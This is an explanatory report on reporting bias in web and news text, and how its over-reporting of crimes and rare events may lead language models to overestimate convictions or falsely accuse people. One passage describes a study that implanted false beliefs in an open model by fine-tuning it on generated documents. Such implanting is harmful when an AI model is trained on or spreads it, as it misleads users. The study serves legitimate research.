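# Reporting bias in web text and the false beliefs it gives language models about people

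## What is reporting bias, and how can it give a language model a false belief?

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens or is true and how often people write about it. People write about what is unusual, alarming or important to them, and leave out what their readers already know. They write news stories, court reports and sometimes a book about a murder, but nothing about a quiet day at work. The written record is therefore a skewed sample of the world, and would be even if every sentence in it were true.

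The skew matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn about the world mostly from text. A model that assumed events happen as often as they appear in text would overestimate how common plane crashes and murders are. It might also overestimate how many people have done something wrong, because people write far more about someone who commits a crime than about someone who doesn't. AI systems have accused real people of crimes they did not commit, and reporting bias is one of several possible causes.

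### How a language model learns, and what it can believe

A language model learns from a collection of text called a corpus. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the training text for Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, describes a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text that other models generated. The company cleaned this mix by removing duplicates, among other things.

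In pretraining, the first and largest training run, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over the whole corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the process as fitting one probability distribution to another. If p(x) is the probability of a text x in the training distribution and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it, pretraining lowers the average of −log p̂(x) over texts drawn from p, which reaches its minimum when p̂ equals p. This average depends only on the two distributions of text, and not on how often the events described happen in the world. If "murdered" is more common than "hugged" in the corpus, a perfectly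 fitted model will also produce it more often.

Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and reward good answers until it behaves as an assistant. Fine-tuning can suppress some of the errors that pretraining leaves behind, and Kalai and colleagues give common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples.

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. For practical purposes, we can say that a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, or acts on it, consistently across differently worded questions. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Under it, a model that gives one wrong answer and then a different one on the next attempt has made an error but doesn't hold a belief.

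Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a description of this kind fits real systems. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Similarly, larger models more often passed the consistency checks in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems.

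Text can also give a model a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 generated documents that all supported a single falsehood, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One such falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests were indirect, such as asking the model to write code for a smart oven. For most kinds of falsehood, the models applied the false claim in these tasks and maintained it when a second model argued against it. They abandoned claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, more easily than invented but plausible recent events, such as a named golfer turning down a move to a rival league. A false accusation is usually plausible too, since nothing else the model has learned rules it out. However, these documents stated their falsehoods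 outright, whereas reporting bias would have to produce a false belief from true documents, through their proportions alone.

### What people write about and what they leave out

The blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016) traces the term "reporting bias" to Benjamin Van Durme's 2010 dissertation. It gives the example that English speakers mention black sheep so often that someone relying only on text would struggle to work out that most sheep aren't black. Similarly, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) points out that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books.

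*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) sets out the problem in full. Gordon and Van Durme wrote it for researchers whose programs collected general knowledge from text. Those programs mostly relied on repetition, treating a claim as more likely to be true the more often it appeared. To test that assumption, Gordon and Van Durme picked facts whose real frequency most people roughly know and looked up how often matching phrases appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

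Body parts are the clearest example because nearly everyone has the same ones. In the corpus, "his", "her", "my" or "your" came before "eye" or "eyes" 18,455,030 times, before "spleen" 47,216 times and before "gallbladder" 17,419 times. The pattern is similar for actions. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times, although everyone breathes constantly and very few people ever murder anyone. "Won the race" occurred 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

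Word counts like these are rough, because "murdered" also describes victims and many mentions of breathing probably come from novels. The counts also depend on the method of collection. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may have eyes". Knext extracted the claim that a person may breathe 41,215 times and the claim that a person may murder someone 16,890 times. This reverses the order of the raw counts, partly because Knext discards any mention of murder without a stated victim. An earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims had already cast doubt on repetition as a guide. Judges preferred claims found at least twice to those found once, but further repetitions brought hardly any improvement.

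Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people write this way. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation is cooperative and follows certain maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more so. Rudinger (2017), in *Bias in Text*, a seminar talk, gives the example of someone asking what you are doing. You answer that you are reading a paper for class. "Breathing, and occasionally blinking" would be just as true, but it wouldn't help the person asking. The second reason is that writers want readers, so they write about subjects that interest people, however rare those subjects are.

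The two causes do not always have the same effect, so Gordon and Van Durme split them into five hypotheses. People seldom state the expected as their main point, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that a man has two. They do report what they value even when it is unsurprising, so a story about a forest fire covers the houses and the people but leaves out the chipmunks. They also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, like a scratch on someone's left arm. The skew differs between kinds of writing, since a sports page and a business paper over-report different things. Finally, people rarely write down knowledge they had before they could talk, such as that a solid object cannot be in two places at once.

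A criminal conviction tends to be heavily reported because it is unexpected, people care about it, and whole genres of writing cover it. Writers rarely mention that someone has no conviction, because everyone already assumes it.

### From reporting rates to a formula

Gordon and Van Durme compared United States crash statistics for 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" or "plane accident" appeared in web text. Per mile travelled, motorcycles crashed most often, about once every 122,000 miles, and planes least often, about once every 80 million. Yet the text contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes. Dividing mentions by crashes gives a reporting rate, the average number of mentions per crash.

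| Kind of crash | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash | Share of crashes | Share of mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 | 0.002% | 23.0% |

The mentions per crash are only illustrative, because the crash figures cover one country in one year, while web pages from around 2006 also discussed crashes from earlier years and other countries. Still, this mismatch would have to cause enormous errors to explain the gap between 0.4 and 7,300.

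The same arithmetic works for any set of events or facts:

share of a kind in text = (true share × reporting rate) ÷ (the sum of true share × reporting rate over all kinds)

For comparing two kinds, odds are easier to handle than shares. The sum drops out, and what remains is

odds in text = true odds × reporting ratio

where the reporting ratio is the reporting rate of one kind divided by that of the other. Plane crashes stood to car crashes at about 1 to 52,000. The reporting ratio between them is about 18,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of roughly 1 to 3, which is what the counts of mentions show. The formula is bookkeeping and holds by definition, so all the factual content lies in the reporting rates. In the case of eyes and spleens the true odds are close to even, and the text odds of about 390 to 1 are almost pure reporting ratio.

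Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of American deaths in 2023 with the share of news articles from the same year that mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths under study and 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. For heart disease it was about a tenth, so the reporting ratio between a homicide and a death from heart disease was roughly 450. The explanation given is that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day. This is close to Gordon and Van Durme's second cause.

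Those ratios also need some caution because some of the coverage doesn't correspond to an American death. In the methods document for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) explains that the count includes articles about causes and prevention, and about terrorism in foreign conflicts. Acisu found broadly similar shares across more than 200 American news outlets, so the skew is unlikely to be limited to a few newspapers.

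### What the formula implies about people

Here is a similar example about people instead of crashes, with invented numbers. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a criminal conviction, and writers mention each convicted person 200 times as often as anyone else. A population of one million then has 1,000 convicted people and 999,000 others. If each of the others is mentioned once, the convicted people get 200,000 mentions. About 17% of the 1,199,000 mentions are then of someone with a conviction, while the base rate, meaning the true share in the population, is 0.1%.

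The result depends heavily on the reporting ratio. A ratio of 20 would give 2%, and a ratio of 2,000 would give 67%. The size of the corpus has no effect because it isn't in the formula. Collecting more text of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the skewed share but doesn't reduce the skew. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) make this argument about image captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in a web collection of billions express what is absent from the picture. People don't caption a photo of a dog and a cat to say there are no parrots. A larger collection has the same gap because people describe pictures the same way however many captions are collected.

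The formula has a limiting case in which the reporting rate of some group is zero. Gordon and Van Durme retell an anecdote about Cyc, a long-running project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in its database were. Every entry could have been correct, but with obscure people entirely missing, no reweighting of the entries could have recovered the true share of famous people. Cyc's staff chose the entries themselves, so the anecdote also shows that a skewed selection by people is enough to produce the error, without any counting of words.

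A skewed share in the text produces a false belief only after two further steps, either of which can fail. The model has to learn the skewed share during training, which fitting p̂ to p encourages, and then use it to answer a question about the world. Among people as the text presents them, 17% are convicted, so a model that gave this figure for people described on web pages would be right. The model makes a mistake when it bases an answer about a neighbour or a job applicant on the same figure.

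Text also contains evidence that can correct its skew. Almanacs and government reports state crash rates and conviction rates outright. Gordon and Van Durme list subtler clues. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that the speaker expected it to break, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. A program that counts phrases misses most of these clues, but a learner with a better grasp of language could use them. Only tests on trained models can show how far language models do so. People do not always correct for the skew either. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) draws a parallel with blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the inadequate colour information in what sighted people say.

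Reporting bias can make a model overestimate the chance that a person has a conviction without making it accuse that person of having one. In the invented example, a model that fully absorbed the skew would give a stranger a 17% chance of having a conviction. That is 170 times too high, and it could do harm if someone used the model to screen applicants. But it is still well under one half, so a model that chose the likelier answer would output that the stranger had no conviction. Reporting bias alone would push the figure past one half only if the reporting ratio exceeded 999. A flat accusation against a named person therefore needs either a very large ratio or some additional cause. The wording of the question may be such a cause. A request for the details of someone's trial resembles crime reporting, where the share of convicted people is much higher than in text as a whole.

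### Errors that reporting bias does not explain

If a model consistently and wrongly states that a certain man has been convicted of fraud, the simplest explanation may be that somebody published the falsehood. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, which repetition does not make reliable. Kalai and colleagues classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out". Deleting every false sentence from the corpus would remove errors copied from false text but not reporting bias, since plane crashes would still make up nearly a quarter of the mentions of crashes. The source of an individual error can be hard to identify, though. Knext extracted 126 instances of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, against 327 of the reverse. Some of those 126 may come from mistaken or fanciful writing, and others from misread sentences that denied the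 claim.

Rudinger treats prejudice as a source of error separate from reporting bias. Reporting bias distorts the proportions of real events, whereas prejudice can put an association into text with no event behind it. Rudinger's examples come from a dataset for which crowd workers read a photo's caption and wrote sentences that were true, possibly true or false of the photo. One caption described an African American man looking at butchered meat. For the false sentence, a worker wrote that a black man is in jail, though the caption didn't mention jail.

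Prejudice and reporting bias overlap. If prejudice leads newspapers to cover one group's crimes more heavily than the same crimes by another group, the reporting rates differ and the same formula applies. Associations in text can also be accurate. Rudinger cites work by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who found that the names of occupations with a higher share of women were generally more strongly associated with words for women in web text. So a pattern that looks like a stereotype may result from prejudice or over-reporting, or it may accurately reflect the statistics, and finding out which requires outside data on the true shares.

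The remaining kind of error is invention. Kalai and colleagues asked a capable open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model must either have learned the date or guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors arise even when the training text contains none. Under their assumptions, a well-fitted pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors don't depend on any skew towards alarming content. The three dates also don't amount to a belief in the behavioural sense, since the model does not stick to any of them.

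Invention and reporting bias could easily work together in the case of the man and the fraud conviction. Most people appear in text rarely or never, so a model asked about one of them often has no information and may guess. If reporting bias didn't affect the guesses, they would include flattering errors, such as false prizes and degrees, as well as damaging ones, and crimes would appear about as often as they do in the population. If it did, the guesses would include whatever writers over-report more often than the base rates justify. Writers over-report prizes as well as crimes (the same web text contained "won the academy award" 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times), so reporting bias predicts too many false honours as well as too many false crimes, and it wouldn't be enough to explain a model that produced only the crimes.

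## Do language models copy, correct or amplify the skew in their text?

Researchers need three numbers to tell whether a model copies, corrects or amplifies the skew in its text: how common something is in the world, how often people write about it, and how common it is according to the model. If the model's figure matches the text, the model has copied the skew. If the figure is closer to the truth, the model has corrected some of the skew, and if it is further from the truth than the text is, the model has amplified the skew. Many studies have only two of the three numbers, so they can show that a model is wrong but not that reporting bias is the reason.

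The model's own estimate is the hardest figure to get. One method is to measure the probability the model gives to "arrested" after the words "The person is". But pretraining fits a model to text, so a high probability may only reflect, accurately, how often people write that sentence. The other method is to ask the model how many people get arrested, which comes closer to testing a belief. The early experiments mostly relied on word probabilities.

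### Murder, marriage and breathing in early models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder and breathing on three models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. All three are tiny by today's standards, and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Shwartz and Choi gave each model short sentences about people with a word missing and recorded its scores for about twenty actions, from thinking to being murdered. They compared these scores with American statistics on how often each action happens in a lifetime and with counts of similar phrases in web text.

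When BERT completed "The person is", its most likely verb was "killed", at 7.5%, and "arrested" was among the ten most likely for both BERT and RoBERTa. In a separate test, models continued a story about a man who received a parking ticket. With one setting, GPT-2 wrote that he "was arrested and charged".

Shwartz and Choi compared whole distributions with the true frequencies using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The text counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so all three models were further from the true frequencies than the text was. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models do better than text counts on some things people leave unsaid, such as blinking, but exaggerate rare and newsworthy events and so amplify the bias.

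The divergence is a poor measure of how models treat murder, though, because it weights each action by its true frequency, and thinking, breathing and blinking make up 89% of the true total. A more direct check is to take the figures in the appendix and divide the score for murder by the score for a more ordinary action.

| Murders for every | US statistics | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
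| Breath | almost 0 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| Marriage | 0.003 | 6.3 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| Death | 0.004 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

All three models corrected some of the skew relative to marriage, although even RoBERTa still overestimated murder more than a hundredfold. BERT and RoBERTa worsened the skew relative to death. BERT scored murder above death, even though everyone who is murdered dies. This is partly because the score for murder also covers the word "killed", but it still shows that the scores are far from being estimates of frequency. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge this, and used the scores because other researchers treat them as a rough measure of plausibility. Arrests are harder to check this way because the appendix treats the FBI's arrest rate for a single year as a lifetime rate.

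The models' errors also varied with their training text. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimated how often people die because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

Gordon and Van Durme had hoped that a better learner could use sentences about disappointed expectations, such as the one about the dropped glass that didn't break. Shwartz and Choi tried this on a test in which a model picks the more likely of two causes or effects. They had each model also score sentences of the form "this happened, yet surprisingly that did not", and accuracy usually fell. One model wrongly rated as plausible a sentence about a cook who ran out of onions and whose eyes, for some reason, did not water. The model had learned that onions go with watering eyes but did not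 properly account for the "not".

### Colour, and the first sign that size helps

Colour is easier to test than murder, because people mostly agree on what colour a carrot is. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had crowd workers rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. One colour dominates for 198 of the objects. As reporting bias predicts, a colour word precedes the names of those objects in Google's scanned books only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects, such as shirts, that come in any colour.

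Paik and colleagues then tested 14 text-only models of the GPT-2 and RoBERTa generation. On average, the models' colour rankings correlated at about 0.63 with the text counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings (1 would mean the same order). So the models had mostly copied the skew in the text. On average they also amplified it slightly, by about 5% for objects with one typical colour. However, the best version of RoBERTa came a little closer to the human ratings than the text counts did. A model trained on both pictures and text did better than the text-only ones. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone puts a natural limit on what a model can understand.

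Tests on larger models soon cast doubt on that conclusion. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* used the same 521 objects to test OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters. For objects with one typical colour, picking the most frequent colour in the text gives the right answer 43.9% of the time. The smallest GPT-3 model scored 19.7% and the largest 82.3%, while the largest PaLM scored 80.8%. Of the ten PaLM errors the researchers examined, only one was clearly the model's mistake (red picnic baskets). The others came from ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built.

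The correlations follow a similar pattern. Across all the objects, GPT-3's agreement with the text counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57 over the three smaller sizes, then levelled off at 0.56. Its agreement with people kept rising, from 0.25 to 0.62. A small model may therefore be too weak to learn the skew, while a medium one learns it and a large one starts to correct it.

These scores come from prompts that included five worked examples. Without the examples, the same PaLM model named the right colour only 53.0% of the time, and GPT-3 71.2%. PaLM had evidently learned more about colours than it showed without the examples. Perhaps they made it clearer that the question was about typical objects rather than likely wording.

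The paper offers two possible reasons for the improvement. The true colour may appear in longer passages, which larger models remember better and which are missed by counts of two- and three-word phrases. In that case the models have memorised a different part of the text instead of correcting the skew by reasoning. Or larger models may have learned what "most" implies. People often write "green bananas", but they probably don't write "most bananas are green".

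### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Accusations are about events rather than fixed properties such as colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested five models, released between 2018 and 2023 and with up to 30 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom. A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability.

When one sentence in a pair described something impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher, the models chose correctly 93 to 98% of the time, and people always did. When it described something merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, the models' accuracy fell to 74 to 84%, against 95% for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but none matched people. In a smaller set of 38 pairs, such as a cop arresting a criminal and the criminal arresting the cop, people got every pair right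 and the models got 79 to 89%.

Reporting bias could explain this pattern by making unlikely events look about as common as likely ones, whereas impossible events hardly appear in text at all. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it against counts of events in the training text. Some errors don't fit it well. Most of the models scored a trainee teaching a craftsman higher than a craftsman teaching a trainee, although the news probably doesn't often report trainees teaching craftsmen.

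The models' scores also depended heavily on which words a sentence used. A sentence made of common words tended to get a high probability in either word order, so the scores for its plausible and implausible versions rose and fell together. Human ratings did not show this pattern. Sentences describing impossible events also often break a simple rule of language, such as the rule that only people buy things, which a model can learn without knowing how often anything happens.

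### Captions and the limits of scale

The clearest evidence that reporting bias itself causes errors comes from models that learn from captioned pictures. Kamath and colleagues looked for four kinds of information that people tend to leave out of captions: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They searched caption collections for words such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". They then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because a matching word can have another meaning, as when "under" introduces a price. In LAION, a collection of captions from the web, an estimated 0.1% of captions expressed a position, 1.7% a count, 0.1% an absence and 0.2% an order in time. For comparison, 3.2% contained the word "black".

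They then tested models on choosing the right caption or number for a picture. People scored 100% on all four kinds of question, and open models scored 54 points lower on average. Versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, scored between 11 and 16% on negation, below the 25% expected from guessing. These models ignored the word "not", so they picked captions naming things that were in the picture.

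To test whether scale would help, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size and in the amount of training data. Bigger versions did no better on positions or order in time. They improved very slightly on negation, but their error rate was still around 87%. Counting did improve, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help, and made three of the four scores worse.

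Commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on positions and 97% on order in time, but only 65% on negation. The models' developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or carefully chosen data made the difference. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 do. CLIP's failures also come partly from its training method. CLIP is trained only to pick out the right picture from a batch, which it can usually do from the objects alone, so it can ignore the "not" even when a caption contains one.

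Unusually, Kamath and colleagues also changed what people wrote, by paying volunteers to caption the same 100 pictures under four sets of instructions, three of them adapted from existing caption datasets.

| What the instructions asked for | Position | Count | Negation | Order in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing specific (COCO) | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Counts and positions (LLaVA-1.5) | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
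| Counts and positions (PixMo) | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| All four (new instructions) | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

People writing captions could easily describe what was absent or what would happen next, but they hardly ever did so unless asked. Asking for one kind of information did little to elicit the others. Asking for longer captions also did little. With a minimum of 50 words, writers gave about twice as many counts and positions but still no negations.

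Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to pretrain a model on captions of this kind, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. Its score on counting rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to only 50.7%, so the extra counting examples added about four points. The gain is small, but it supports a causal link because only the mix of data differed.

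Machine-written text has the same problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data and was instructed to include counts and positions. Negation and temporal order were still rare in that data, and many of the positions were wrong. This matters more now that developers add generated text to their corpora, because a model that has learned to leave out what people leave out may pass those omissions on.

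### Which kinds of skew can scale repair?

A much larger model overcame the skew for colours but not for captions because the missing information is of different kinds. Few people write that bananas are yellow, but a large corpus presumably contains ripening guides, recipes and children's books from which a reader could work it out. These clues help to predict other words, so training rewards a network large enough to pick them up. More text also brings more clues.

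A caption that says "a cat and a dog" doesn't indicate which animal is on the left, and more captions like it wouldn't help. Kamath and colleagues left colours out of their study because "black" looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, so a model can learn it from common pairings and apply it to rare ones. This is harder with "before", because the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam.

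A language model can learn from text how common criminal convictions are, because governments publish the figures, but it usually can't learn that a particular person has never been charged, because people rarely write that down.

PaLM's score rose from 53% to 81% when it was given five examples, which suggests that a model can learn something from its text and still fail to use it.

### What models estimate about populations

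If governments publish the base rates, models should be able to learn them. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) has the three numbers needed to test this: how often diseases are mentioned near words for race in online text, the real prevalence of the diseases, and GPT-4's estimates. The text understated tuberculosis among Hispanic people rather than exaggerating it, since they appeared near mentions of the disease much less often than its real prevalence would suggest. GPT-4's estimate was well above the share in the text, so in this case, at least, the model did not simply reproduce co-occurrence counts.

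The broadest test is less encouraging. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, built 169 tasks from ten sources of American data, including the census, health surveys, a survey of drug use, labour statistics and FBI arrest figures. They measured the distance between the model's percentages and the real ones, and turned it into a score:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the truth ÷ baseline's distance from the truth)

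The baseline is a guess that needs no knowledge, such as giving every answer the same probability. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 100 if it is statistically indistinguishable from the real data.

Plečko and colleagues asked each question in two ways. In the first, they asked, for example, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and read off the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". The best open models averaged 22 on the simpler tasks, which split the population by one characteristic, and 17 on those that combined several. In the second, they asked directly for the probability that such a person had used it, and the best scores rose to 41 and 33. The gap suggests that the probability a model gives to "yes" is a poor guide to the estimate it would give if asked, which is also a reason to be cautious about the older experiments with word probabilities.

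OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from the first half of 2025, did better than the open models on the tasks they were given, but still not well. Giving the national average for every group would have scored 46 on those tasks. Relative to that baseline, all the models would have scored close to zero. Letting GPT-4.1 search the web made no difference on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, although eight concerned marijuana use, on which the government publishes survey data. Fine-tuning on samples of the real data helped only a little.

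The models did best on arrests, census data, degrees and occupations. Their arrest scores don't show that they have an accurate picture of how common crime is, because the questions covered only the sex and race of the people arrested for each type of crime. A model could overestimate the number of criminals a hundredfold and still get full marks on the share who are men. Everyone in these questions has been arrested, so the reporting ratio between arrested people and everyone else doesn't affect the answers. The answers can still be skewed if writers cover the arrests of some groups more heavily than others.

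The scores also don't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low. Suppose that 3% of a group has used cocaine. On the more complex tasks, the baseline includes the guess that nobody has, which is off by three percentage points. A model that answered 6% would be off by the same amount and score 0. If models absorb reporting bias, they should overestimate conspicuous behaviour. Testing this would require the signed errors and counts of how often people write about each behaviour. Plečko and colleagues report only the size of the errors and do not compare them with the text.

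In a more recent test on mental health, *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) collected 28,800 simulated patient responses from four models and found that they did not match the epidemiology of any real population. The errors persisted under both ways of framing the task, and the error for a combination of patient characteristics was not the sum of the errors for each one. A constant reporting ratio for each group would produce more regular errors. But simulating patients is a different task from estimating how many there are, and a model could estimate the right rate while still simulating too many dramatic cases.

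### From bananas to people

The findings on colour apply only partly to people. A model can name the most common colour of an object without accurately estimating each colour's share. It could estimate that 30% of bananas are green when the real share is 5%, and still answer "yellow". Similarly, a model could greatly overestimate how many people have a criminal conviction and still correctly answer that most have none. A score of 80% on typical colours therefore doesn't rule out this kind of overestimate, which would matter to a job applicant.

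Shwartz and Choi tested what language models predict about people and found that they greatly overestimate how common murder is. However, the study measured word probabilities in models that are now more than six years old, and larger models have since improved on the colour task that models of that generation failed. Current models would probably give a sensible figure if someone asked them for the murder rate. The tests of population estimates give some reason to doubt that they use that figure when they write about a stranger.

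Captions resemble the case of a named person more closely than colours do, because the missing fact is about one particular picture, not pictures in general. Knowing how many dogs most photos contain doesn't tell a model how many are in this one, but a model that has learned to count can count the dogs in the picture. If a model's text doesn't mention that a certain man was never charged with anything, the model has only the base rate to go on, unless it can search for a document that mentions it.

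## What does the written record leave out about individual people?

A newspaper can report an arrest within hours, but a court may take months or years to decide the case, and by then the reporter has often stopped following it. When that happens, the public text about the suspect contains the accusation but not the outcome.

### How an arrest stays on the record

American newspapers have run crime blotters, columns of short items about local arrests and offences, since the 1830s. Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, explains that these items are popular with readers and cheap to produce, because reporters mostly rewrite what the police give them. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why journalists need to think twice about reporting on arrests* (2019), a former breaking-news reporter recalls that on deadline she could hope for, at best, a name, an age, a charge and a quote from the police.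 Defence lawyers often decline to comment and advise their clients to do the same, so these items rarely include the suspect's side.

The same article describes what happened to Darcell Trotter. In 2012 prosecutors charged him and his twin brother with sexual assault, and the Lincoln Journal Star, a Nebraska newspaper, published a brief item about it. Prosecutors dropped the charges after the accuser recanted and pleaded guilty to falsifying her report. Trotter phoned several publications to ask them to remove the story, and some did. Seven years later the Journal Star's item was still on the first page of Google results for his name.

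Civil lawsuits can leave the same kind of trace. *Fair and accurate reporting of court proceedings* (Cochrane, 2026) describes a fraud claim filed in New York in February 2025 against the British filmmaker Beau Kerouac. The Independent reported the claim three days later. The allegations were false, but the newspaper did not apologise until October 2026, in open court, after Kerouac had taken legal action.

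In June 2021 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, stopped naming suspects in minor crime stories. Daniszewski explains in *Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories* that AP usually doesn't report how these cases end, so it may not know whether prosecutors later dropped or reduced the charges, or whether a court acquitted the suspect. The original story stays online and can make it hard for the suspect to find a job. AP still names suspects in serious cases such as murders, partly because it expects to keep covering them.

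### Which crimes and outcomes reach the news

Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, counted the local crime stories in six American newspapers in March 2014. The papers covered the cities with the highest and lowest crime rates in each of three size classes. They compared the stories with FBI figures for an average month. Adding up their counts for the six papers gives a reporting rate for each kind of crime.

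| Crime | Recorded crimes | Stories | Stories per crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 46 | 64 | 1.4 |
| Robbery | 891 | 27 | 0.03 |
| Aggravated assault | 1,863 | 33 | 0.02 |
| Theft | 5,060 | 32 | 0.006 |
| Burglary | 2,612 | 12 | 0.005 |

On average, a murder therefore received about 300 times as many stories as a burglary. The figures are rough because some of the FBI data came from other years and a paper may run many stories about one murder. The El Paso Times, for example, ran 14 stories on murder in a month when the FBI data suggest there was about one murder.

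The seriousness of a crime doesn't fully determine its coverage. Mostafazadeh Davani, Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reporting the Unreported*, trained a program to find reports of hate crimes, homicides and kidnappings among about 370,000 local news stories. Across 159 cities, hate crimes received less coverage relative to FBI counts than homicides or kidnappings did. Of the 658 stories the researchers checked that the program had labelled as hate crimes in cities without FBI data, only 315 were correct, and many of the others merely mentioned a minority group. But such errors would inflate the measured coverage of hate crimes, so they don't explain the gap. The FBI counts are also too low, because victims report only about half of hate crimes to the police.

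In Dailey and Wenger's sample, 65% of the crime stories also had only one source, and police officers were the most common source at every paper. *Constructing criminality* analyzed 41 national news articles about Americans who faced prosecution over self-managed abortions and found that reporters presumed guilt by treating police statements as objective accounts.

The best evidence on missing outcomes comes from the Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *How the Houston Chronicle's Coverage of Bond Misinforms the Public* (2022). The center examined 219 Chronicle articles from 2015 to 2021 about people accused of a crime while free on bond (awaiting trial outside jail). It found that 196 (89%) focused on the allegation and not on how the case ended. The articles covered 270 separate charges in the county, of which 83 had been dismissed, 49 had ended in a guilty plea or verdict, and 120 were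 still open at the time of the study. Across the county, 57% of the cases closed in 2021 were dismissed. A dismissal doesn't prove innocence, but someone who read only the arrest story wouldn't know about it.

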